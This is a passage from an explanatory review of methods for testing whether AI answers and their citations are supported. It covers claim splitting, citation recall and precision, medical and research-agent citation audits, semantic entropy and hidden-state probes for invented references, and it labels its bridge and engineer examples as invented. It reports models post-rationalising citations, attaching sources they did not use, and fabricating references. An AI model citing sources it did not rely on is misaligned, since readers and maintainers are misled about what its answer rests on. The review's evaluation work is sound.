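where A is the checker's accuracy on text of that complexity, e is the error from one search, and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches. A weak checker gains a lot from simpler claims. A strong one handled the whole text well to begin with, so it gains little and still pays for the extra errors. Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e, so the formula only describes the trade-off and cannot predict when splitting will pay.

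How verdicts are combined also matters. Suppose a text fails if any claim fails, and the checker independently passes 95% of true claims. An entirely true text then passes 86% of the time if it has three claims, but only 60% of the time if it has ten. To reduce this effect, Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the claims' scores, which gives low scores more weight, and pass the text if the mean is above 0.5. This can hide an error in a long text. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.51 and the text passes. *DecMetrics* (2025), which requires support for every claim, reports a slight drop in performance and attributes it to inessential claims that are hard to verify.

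Hu and colleagues' best evidence for the trade-off comes from a test that controlled both the length of the text and the number of claims. They built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and told GPT-4o how many claims to split each text into. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For six-sentence texts, it rose from 0.68 without splitting to 0.79 with two claims, and for nine-sentence texts, from 0.62 to 0.73 with six. The best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences, whereas FActScore's method splits text into far more claims than sentences.

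A second test of length is less convincing. Hu and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them. Splitting these longer claims helped MiniCheck by at most one point, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. The researchers also kept the original labels, although some of the added sentences may have been unsupported.

Bad splits caused much of the loss of accuracy. FActScore's method often cut simple facts into redundant pieces, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. When the team revised FActScore's splits using GPT-4o's feedback on these faults, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly higher than without splitting. The same process raised accuracy by only one point for VeriScore's splits, which had fewer redundant pieces.

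Later work found that the benefit of splitting also depends on the evidence supplied for each smaller claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on a set of claims in which each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the checker got the same evidence for every smaller claim, the gain disappeared on that set, and F1 fell by 0.07 on another. A fact-checker in practical use has to find the right evidence for each smaller claim itself, so it may not achieve the full gain. Even good evidence may not be enough. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers improved the search results much more than the verdicts, probably because the checkers had trouble with the numbers themselves.

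Two papers adapt the way claims are split to the checker being used. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checker's confidence to learn how finely to split claims, because confidence closely tracked accuracy across datasets and claim sizes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains a small model to split claims for a particular checker. This model had the highest average F1 of the splitting methods compared, 71.75% over six settings, but did worse with a checker it was not trained for. Neither paper gives a general rule for splitting claims safely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees the pieces together preserve the truth of the original.

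This evidence suggests that a short claim is best left whole if the checker is strong, while a long answer is best split into a few self-contained claims, each with its own evidence. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so if the trade-off is real, they should need less splitting to judge a short text accurately. But these experiments score a single verdict on the whole text, and an editor often needs to know which statement to correct. An editor who saw only the verdict "unsupported" on Voss's biography would not know that the medal is the error. Splitting the biography would show this, but splitting takes more time and computation. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that running VeriScore on a typical 14-sentence answer involves checking 23 claims, with about 60 calls to models and search engines, and takes 100 seconds.

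## How is it tested whether a cited source supports the claim?

Suppose a chatbot says that 57% of the citations in AI answers are false, and cites *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024). The paper exists, the reference has no errors, and the 57% figure appears in the text. But the figure comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted short phrases in documents and counted how often one model then cited those documents. It is not a rate of false citations, so the paper does not support the claim.

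A reference checker would pass this citation. Khajavi and colleagues state that their checker tests whether a work exists and whether its details are right, not whether it supports a particular claim. A person or a model has to compare the claim with the text of the source to find the fault.

### Support, partial support, contradiction and no evidence

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) introduced "attributable to identified sources", a definition that several later tests build on. A statement meets this definition if a reader would agree that it is true, given only what the source says. The definition covers statements that make sense on their own and those that depend on context, such as "It opened two years later". It assumes an idealised "generic speaker" of the language, so tests with real readers have to allow for differences between readers.

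A source can fail to support a claim in several ways. Suppose Pell's book on Eastmere, the invented example from earlier, has one relevant sentence: "The bridge opened in May 1931, two years after work began."

| Claim that cites Pell | Finding |
|---|---|
| The Eastmere bridge opened in 1931. | Support, because the book states it |
| Work on the bridge began in 1929. | Support, because the book implies it |
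| The bridge opened in 1931 and cost £40,000. | Partial support, because the book gives no cost |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | Contradiction |
| Clara Voss designed the bridge. | No evidence either way |

Most automated tests record only "supported" or "not supported". That is enough to score a model, but an editor also needs to know whether the source contradicts the claim or just provides no evidence for it. A contradicted claim is probably an error, while a claim without evidence may be true and need only a better source.

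Some working tools use finer grades. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a system that grades statements as supported, partial or unsupported, with further labels for acceptable and excessive speculation. The system uses fixed rules to find gene and variant identifiers that are missing from the evidence, and a language model reviews each statement separately. If a statement fails either check, the system lowers its grade. This should catch more errors than either check alone, but also raise more false alarms.

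A source can fully support a claim and still not be good enough to rely on. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information, treats whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation as a separate question. For example, a small study of a different group of patients might fully support a medical claim but still be a poor basis for treatment.

### How a test reaches a verdict

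The tester first has to work out which claims a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. They argue that this matches how models usually cite. But if the citation applies only to the last sentence, the earlier ones may wrongly fail the test.

Next, software downloads the source and extracts its text. If the text is long, the software may select the passages that bear on the claim. Then either an entailment model or a model judge compares the claim with the text. A model judge also gets written instructions, and it can output an explanation of its verdict.

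Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE around this comparison. They gave models a question and a few passages of 100 words each, and told them to cite passages for every statement. Two scores describe the result:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that count towards support ÷ all citations

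Despite the names, these are not the precision and recall of a detector. They describe the model's answer, not the test's flags.

For recall, the entailment model processes all the passages cited for a statement together. A citation counts towards precision if the statement has full support and the cited passage either supports the statement alone or is needed for that full support. In this example, passage A gives the bridge's opening date, B gives the date work began, C names the designer and D describes the stonework.

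| Statement | Passages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Building it took two years. | A and B | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| Clara Voss designed it. | C | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| She won a medal for it. | D | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 0.75. Four of the five citations count, so citation precision is 0.8. If the first statement also cited D, recall would stay the same but precision would drop to 4/6, or 0.67, because D adds no support beyond what A already provides.

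The precision rule handles partial support badly. If the first statement cited A along with a passage that dates the opening to "the early 1930s", the second citation would not count, although many readers would find it useful. Gao and colleagues' human annotators accepted partial support, and the entailment model matched their judgments 77.6% of the time on precision and 85.1% on recall.

A model can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying out the first passage and citing it, so Gao and colleagues score correctness and fluency as well. Choosing answers by their citation score also inflates that score. When they sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points on one set of questions, but the score from human annotators rose by only 4.6. About half of the apparent gain came from answers that the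 entailment model scored too highly.

In these 2023 tests, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 74% on ambiguous factual questions and 51% on "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. Those models are obsolete, but the measures are still in use. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes later versions of the measures. Some replace the entailment model with a language model, and one, ALiiCE, evaluates individual claims instead of whole sentences.

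### SourceCheckup and medical answers

In ALCE, models could cite only passages that the benchmark gave them. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested sources that the models chose themselves. Its test, SourceCheckup, began with 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum for medical questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five systems answered it with a list of sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared each statement with every source listed in that answer.

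| System | Working links | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The test is lenient in that a statement passes if any listed source supports it, even one the model cited for something else. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because the systems placed citations so differently that it was hard to tell which source belonged to which statement.

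The figures for GPT-4 with search combine two faults, giving no source and citing a page that does not contain the claim. The first is much easier for a reader to notice. GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers. If those answers were of average length, they would account for about two thirds of its unsupported statements, and about 87% of the statements in its other answers would have had support.

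Support also depended on the type of question. For GPT-4 with search, its sources fully supported close to 80% of answers to the Mayo Clinic questions and about 30% of answers to the Reddit questions. The Mayo Clinic questions came from pages that already contained the answer, so the Reddit figure may be a better guide to what patients see.

To check GPT-4's verdicts as the judge, three doctors graded 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, while two doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more stable than one doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time, so it did about as well as another doctor would. In a separate check, doctors reviewed 110 statements that the judge had found unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with search,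 and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

### Search assistants and research agents since 2025

Current assistants nearly always search the web before citing web pages, and research agents run many searches to write a long report. Most of their links work, but estimates of how often the cited pages support the claims vary widely.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) includes a test of whether the page at each cited URL supports the claim. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, citation accuracy in this test ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The same paper reports that the best system scored 65% on citation quality in DRACO, a 2026 test on 100 tasks that people had brought to the search assistant Perplexity.

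In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across products including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other which sources support it. Comparing the grids distinguishes statements that no listed source supports from those that a listed source supports but that cite the wrong one.

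Perplexity's research agent had the highest share of unsupported statements, at 97.5%. Since at least 40% of its citations were accurate, it must have attached most of them to a few statements. A reader who checked only the cited statements would get a much better impression of the report than one who checked all of it.

In the 2026 test by Onweller and colleagues, the best score was 77% and the lowest among frontier models was 39%, by GPT-5 Mini. These scores are lower than the 2025 results on *DeepResearch Bench*, even though many of the questions came from that benchmark. The tests count different things, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse. For example, Onweller and colleagues fail a claim whenever their judge is uncertain. Newer models have since replaced most of those they tested.

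Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Onweller and colleagues also limited how many times two models could use their search tools and measured the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

More than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic at every setting. The study's explanation is information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine more often attributes a fact to the wrong page. This is plausible, but the test may exaggerate the effect because it compares each claim with one cited page at a time. A sentence that combines facts from two pages therefore fails against both, and a model that has read more pages will probably write more such sentences. The figures for two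 tool calls are also uncertain, because an agent that has barely searched has few pages to cite.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where the errors arise. They tested three open-source systems from the top of the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard in May 2026. Each system is a chain of language model agents in which searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

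The method checks each sentence an agent writes against the text that this agent received. If the input does not fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. If the input does support it, there are three ways for the citation to fail:

- The agent relied on input that had no citation.
- The agent had cited input but left the citation out.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

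Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%, and the researcher agent in 71%. The orchestrator made mistakes in 31%, but it introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports, partly because many of the other agents' sentences never reached the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation faults, where the system had the evidence but the reader could not trace it.

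This helps explain how a report can be mostly accurate and still score badly on source support. It also suggests a fix. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes, citation recall rose by only about 5 percentage points, so most of the problem remained.

### Small checkers and large judges

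An entailment model or a dedicated checker such as MiniCheck has only one task, so it can be far smaller than a general chatbot and cheaper to run. The entailment model in ALCE has 11 billion parameters, and a research group can run it on its own hardware. It agreed with people 85.1% of the time when reading 100-word passages, while GPT-4 reached 88% in SourceCheckup when reading whole web pages. Because the two models read such different amounts of text, these figures do not show that a small model can do the same job.

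In Hu and colleagues' experiments on splitting claims, GPT-4o-mini judged longer, unsplit ChatGPT answers more accurately than MiniCheck, a smaller model also from 2024. Extra training on the task does not guarantee high accuracy, since Onweller and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached an F1 of only about 80%.

Newer judges still disagree with people fairly often. In *DeepTRACE*, the verdicts of a judge based on GPT-5 correlated at 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 pairs, which would mean 81% agreement if the judge and the people each marked half of the pairs as supported. In Hirsch and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences, though agreement is harder to reach when there are several labels to choose from.

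The cost of a test depends heavily on how many comparisons it requires. For a report with 60 statements and 40 sources, checking every statement against every source takes 2,400 comparisons, while checking only the cited sources takes 120 if each statement cites two. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a model to make around 80,000 comparisons because hiring people would have cost too much.

For a large audit, it seems sensible to use a small checker for short passages and a large judge for long documents and doubtful cases. This saves resources but adds a risk, because a checker that reads only short passages depends on another program to find the right ones.

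### Common causes of wrong verdicts

A tester may have only the abstract of a paper, in which case a detail from its methods section will look unsupported even though the paper contains it. The accurate verdict is then "not checked", but leaving such sources out of the score makes the true share of supporting sources uncertain. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of the web addresses because they could not read them. If, for example, 68 of 85 readable sources support their claims, the score is 80%, but with 15 unreadable sources included, the true share could be anywhere from 68% to 83%.

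Selecting the wrong passage can hide real support for a claim or create the appearance of support. Onweller and colleagues give their relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of a page, so it may miss material further down. An extract can also leave out words that change its meaning. "The bridge opened in 1930" would seem to support a claim about the date, even if the full sentence is "The local paper wrongly reported that the bridge opened in 1930". Hirsch and colleagues compared extracts with the full documents and found that 4% of one system's extracts and 6% of another's were missing context.

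Some claims need more than one source. In the ALCE example, neither passage alone supports the statement that the bridge took two years to build. ALCE counts the statement as supported because its entailment model takes both passages together as input. SourceCheckup, *DeepTRACE* and the test by Onweller and colleagues all compare a statement with one source at a time, so they would count it as unsupported. This limitation matters most for research reports, whose purpose is to combine sources.

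A test of source support will pass a false claim if the source itself is wrong, as when Pell misread the town's records. Wu and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that even experts can disagree about whether a medical claim is true, and that a user who has the right page can judge the claim for themselves. This works for a doctor reading a clinical guideline, but less well for a patient who cannot tell a good study from a bad one.

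Finally, people disagree about what counts as support. Before Hirsch and colleagues settled disputes with a third opinion, their annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. This measure removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 85% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. Some disagreements come from careless mistakes, and others from different views on how much a reader may infer. For example, doctors may disagree on whether a page about adults supports a claim about "patients". When annotators disagree, a judge cannot match all of them.

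A judge's errors also make systems look more alike than they are. If the judge is wrong about a share *e* of supported claims and the same share of unsupported ones, then

measured support = true support × (1 − *e*) + (1 − true support) × *e*

If a judge mislabels 12% of supported citations and 12% of unsupported ones, a system whose true support rate is 95% would score 84%, and one whose true rate is 30% would score 35%. Real judges may make one kind of error more often than the other, so the true rate can't be recovered simply by reversing this calculation. But a system that scores in the 80s with such a judge may rarely miscite.

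### Did the model use the source it cites?

A cited document can support a claim without having influenced it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then look for a document that mentions Berlin and cite it. The citation is correct if the document states that Berlin is the capital, but the model would have given the same answer without it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

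Comparing the statement with the document tests only the second condition. To test the third, the researchers changed the documents and checked what Command R+, a model Cohere built to answer questions from retrieved documents, then cited. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added only that phrase to the end of another document, and asked the question again. If the model had cited documents for their evidence, the added phrase should not have led it to cite that other document.

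The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. This is reasonable evidence that the model sometimes cites a document because the words match.

But the paper's summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, claims more than the experiment showed. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited altered documents, not the share of ordinary citations that played no part in the answer. A document about penguins with "Emperor penguin" added may also look like real support. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer, and that others need to repeat it on more models.

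A more direct test would change the fact in the cited source. If someone changed the date in Pell's book to 1935 and the model still answered 1931 and cited Pell, the answer could not have come from the book. Wallat and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it.

Some systems need no experiment, because the software adds the citations after the model has written the answer. Gao and colleagues tested a design in which ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages, and a search program then attached the best match among 100 retrieved passages to each statement.

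| Questions | Citation recall, passages shown first | Citation recall, citations added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 74% | 27% |
| Questions with a list as the answer | 21% | 10% |
| "How" and "why" questions | 51% | 16% |

The answers were about as good. On the ambiguous questions they contained 38% of the expected facts, compared with 40% when the model was given the passages first, and on the "how" and "why" questions they scored higher. Gao and colleagues found that the model often wrote correct statements that did not resemble any retrieved passage, so the search program had little to match them to. A better search program might therefore narrow the gap. The design also allowed only one citation per statement, which ruled out combining support from several passages. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of citing during writing and citing afterwards,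 which found a trade-off between coverage and correctness.

A reader who only wants to confirm the date of the Eastmere bridge can use a supporting citation even if the software added it after writing the answer. The maintainer of a medical assistant also needs to know whether the assistant relied on the cited paper to produce its answer. If a journal retracts the paper and the maintainer deletes it from the assistant's library, an assistant that relied on it may change its answer, but one that added the citation afterwards will probably repeat the claim and cite another paper.

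## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal a fabrication?

The tests above compare an answer with something outside the model, such as a bibliographic record or the text of a source. Other tests use only the model. If a fact occurs many times in the training text, the model should give it a high probability and repeat it when asked again. If the model is inventing an answer, nothing in its training strongly favours one invention over another, so its answers should vary. Tests based on this idea separate many invented references from real ones, but they fail when a model produces the same invention every time.

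### Asking whether a work exists and who wrote it

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computing topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

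The team then questioned each model about its own titles. They asked the direct question, whether the paper exists, ten times and scored the share of answers that contained "yes". They asked the indirect question, who wrote the paper, in three separate sessions. The model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and the score was the average overlap. For the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model gave four names in one session and three entirely different names in another, so the overlap was zero.

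The indirect question comes from advice to detectives, who learn more by asking each witness separately what the suspect was holding than by asking whether it was a gun. A model asked whether a paper exists may answer "yes" ten times just because the title sounds plausible, but to pass the indirect question it has to give the same author names three times.

For GPT-4, the two questions worked about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.887 for the plainest direct question and 0.878 for the indirect one. The indirect question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Averaging the scores from both questions gave the best result for every model, though no method worked well on the smallest Llama 2. These models are all obsolete, but the test's failures are still instructive.

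GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the invented title alone was enough to suggest their names, and the consistent answers made the book look genuine. The test can also make a real paper look fabricated when the model can produce its title but not its authors.

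Agrawal and colleagues call their method "impractically expensive" and acknowledge that checking a publication index would detect invented references more accurately. They tested it on references because the right answer is easy to check, and hoped it would also work for facts that no index lists.

### Asking for the same references again

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran a simpler test on newer models. He asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, for papers on about a hundred topics, giving each prompt three times. Of the references that a model gave in only one of the three answers, 28.6% matched a database record, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in at least two.

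The large gap probably overstates how well repetition separates real works from invented ones. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100, based on the title, authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. About 58% of the references counted as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 references from that range and found that 71 were real. If the references that appeared only once had the same mix, roughly two thirds of them would refer to real works, many with garbled details. Repetition would then separate accurate references from garbled ones as much as real works from invented ones.

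A request for important papers on a topic also has many right answers. A model can name eight real papers in one answer and eight other real papers in the next, and the filter would discard all sixteen. Variation is better evidence of an error when a question has only one right answer, as Agrawal and colleagues' indirect question about a paper's author list does.

### SelfCheckGPT

Most answers are in prose, which is harder to compare than a list of authors. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, samples several more answers to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original answer against them. The more samples fail to support a sentence, the more suspect it is. One version uses an entailment model to make the comparison, and another uses a language model as the judge.

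Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of Clara Voss, the invented engineer from earlier, then samples five more biographies and scores each sentence in the first by the share of the five that do not support it. All five repeat that she designed the Eastmere bridge, so that sentence scores 0. One repeats that she won the Hallam Medal, two name a different prize, and two mention no prize, so the sentence about the medal scores 4/5, or 0.8. If only contradictions count, it scores 2/5, or 0.4.

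SelfCheckGPT's model judge roughly checks whether other samples support a claim, so it will flag true but minor details that most biographies leave out. Its entailment version roughly checks whether other samples contradict the claim, so it can miss an invented detail if they never mention the subject.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on passages GPT-3 had written about people with Wikipedia articles. The method ranked false sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. Those probabilities are a poor guide partly because they depend on wording. A model that always gives the same date but phrases it in many ways will assign each phrasing a low probability.

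### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is a single number that measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

The formula starts from how surprising an answer is. If an answer has probability *p*, its surprise is −ln *p*. This is 0 for an answer that is certain and grows as the answer becomes rarer. The logarithm makes the surprises of independent events add up, because ln(*pq*) = ln *p* + ln *q*. Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by its own probability:

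entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

To compute semantic entropy, a tester goes through these steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, say ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by an entailment model or a language model.
3. Estimate each group's probability. This can be the group's share of the samples, or it can come from the model's token probabilities if those are available.
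4. Apply the formula to the groups.

Suppose a model answers ten times when the Eastmere bridge opened. Six answers mean 1931, three mean 1929 and one means 1935.

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1929 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1935 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten answers agreed, *p* would be 1 and the entropy 0. If they gave ten different years, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would also have an entropy of 2.30, even if they all meant 1931.

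The grouping step can cause errors. "It opened in May 1931" implies "It opened in 1931", but the reverse does not hold, so a strict entailment model puts the two answers in separate groups. If two of the six answers mention May, the groups become 4, 2, 3 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28 although the language model is no less certain of the year.

Ten samples can also miss an alternative answer. If a model gives a different year 10% of the time, the chance that it does not appear in ten samples is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Entropy also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so its answers barely vary and their entropy is close to 0, whether they are right or wrong. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used a temperature of 1 when they needed several answers.

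Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, biomedical questions and mathematical word problems, using Llama 2 and other open models. On average, it ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than entropy over exact wordings or asking the model whether its own answer was true. For biographies written by GPT-4, they split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers. This method is similar to Agrawal and colleagues' indirect question about authorship, but it can be applied to any claim.

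They limit their method to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. The experiment by Tan and colleagues described earlier is consistent with that limit, since semantic entropy detected errors that varied across samples but not those that stayed the same.

Measuring semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation, because the tester needs ten answers instead of one and up to 45 comparisons between them. Kossen, Han and colleagues therefore trained probes in 2024 to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states for a single answer.

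### Reading the hidden states

A probe can also be trained to predict errors directly. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long answers, then used a separate model with web search to label the names, dates and other specific details as real or invented. Each labeled token's hidden state was paired with its label to form a training example.

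The simplest probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the score would be 0.67. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but scoring them takes very little computation compared with generating the token. A probe can therefore score each token as the model writes it, and an interface could highlight a doubtful name before the sentence ends. Obeso and colleagues report that their probes detected invented entities in long answers better than semantic entropy, which takes far more computation.

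Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, applied probes to the separate parts of a reference. They first had nine open models generate about 108,000 references on 50 computing topics, then checked every field against the OpenAlex index and, in doubtful cases, by web search. Author lists were wrong most often. Qwen2.5-32B, the model they chose for probing, got 40% of titles right but only 13% of author lists when asked for 15 references at a time.

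Each field had its own probe, trained on that field's tokens. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on topics that were not in the training data. When each probe was tested on the other four fields, its AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to chance, so a probe trained to recognise wrong authors is nearly useless for recognising wrong titles.

This is compatible with Obeso and colleagues' result because their probes cover names, dates and citations together. A probe trained on many kinds of detail can learn a cue for each, while one trained only on author names sees no examples of wrong years. Training data for a citation detector should therefore include errors in every citation field. The cues also vary by subject, since *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) finds that different neurons predict hallucination in different domains.

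It is less clear what the probes detect. Chen and colleagues ask whether the model is committed to an error before it writes anything, but they can't tell from this experiment because their probes read the tokens of a finished reference. Some of the signal may also come from features visible in the text. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, where the model has done little processing, and became weaker in later layers. One would expect this pattern if the probe mostly learned which years tend to be wrong.

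In Naser's data, a classifier that used only features of the citation text, such as the number of authors, the year and the presence of "et al.", reached an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on average for models left out of its training. The two studies used different references and definitions of an error, so their figures are not directly comparable. A probe's accuracy is evidence about a model's uncertainty only if the probe beats a text-only classifier on the same references.

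Chen and colleagues also tried to show that particular neurons cause the errors. For each field, they selected 30 to 224 neurons, out of nearly 1.8 million, whose activity predicted errors. They then switched these neurons off and had the model generate references again.

| Field | Accuracy before | After switching off the field's neurons | After switching off random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
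| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and authors improved, but years and venues got worse. Each condition involved only about 100 references, so the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven references. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four had a much larger effect. It reduced title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also reduced author accuracy to zero and year accuracy to 10.6%, which looks more like general damage than a mechanism specific to titles. The random control only covered switching neurons off, so it can't rule out general damage. The evidence that these neurons predict errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause them.

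### When the same invention comes back

If a model gives the same false answer in every sample, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it is for a fact that the model reproduces reliably. SelfCheckGPT finds support for the false sentence in every sample, and a repetition filter keeps that sentence. Changing the entropy threshold does not help, because any threshold that flags these errors also flags every other answer with an entropy of 0, including all the correct ones.

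Stable errors therefore limit recall. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a set of questions and repeats 30 of them in every sample. A test of variation can catch at most 70% of the errors without also flagging every stable correct answer. If a better model makes 40 errors and 30 are again stable, the limit for the same test falls to 25%. These numbers are invented, but Tan and colleagues found that unstable errors became rarer in larger models while stable ones did not, so the limit probably falls as models improve.

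An invented reference can stay the same when the model is asked again, even though many combinations of authors, title and journal are possible. Naser argues that a fabricated reference varies because nothing in the training data anchors it, but its parts usually do have anchors. For example, a model is most likely to credit any book with "Introduction to Operations Research" in its title to Hillier and Lieberman, whether or not the book exists.

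Spennemann (2026) studied "Education Governance and Datafication", an invented work that recurs in published papers and is attributed to two real researchers, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. The Digital Humanities Now editors' summary of the study, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, describes such citations as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

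Spennemann collected 137 papers connected with the invented Williamson and Piattoeva citation and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. This rate can't be generalized to all invented citations, because the search started from one already known to be common. Some of the duplicates may also come from authors who copied the reference from one another. But Spennemann also examined ten AI-written essays on datafication and school governance. Most of their references were real or partly accurate, but 9.2% were invented. One of the invented references exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson and Piattoeva citation, which copying between authors can't explain.

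Repetition in print can make a fabricated citation more stable. Once enough papers and web pages contain it, developers may include those papers and pages in the training text of later models. A model may then reproduce the false citation as reliably as a real one.

### Comparing with a second model

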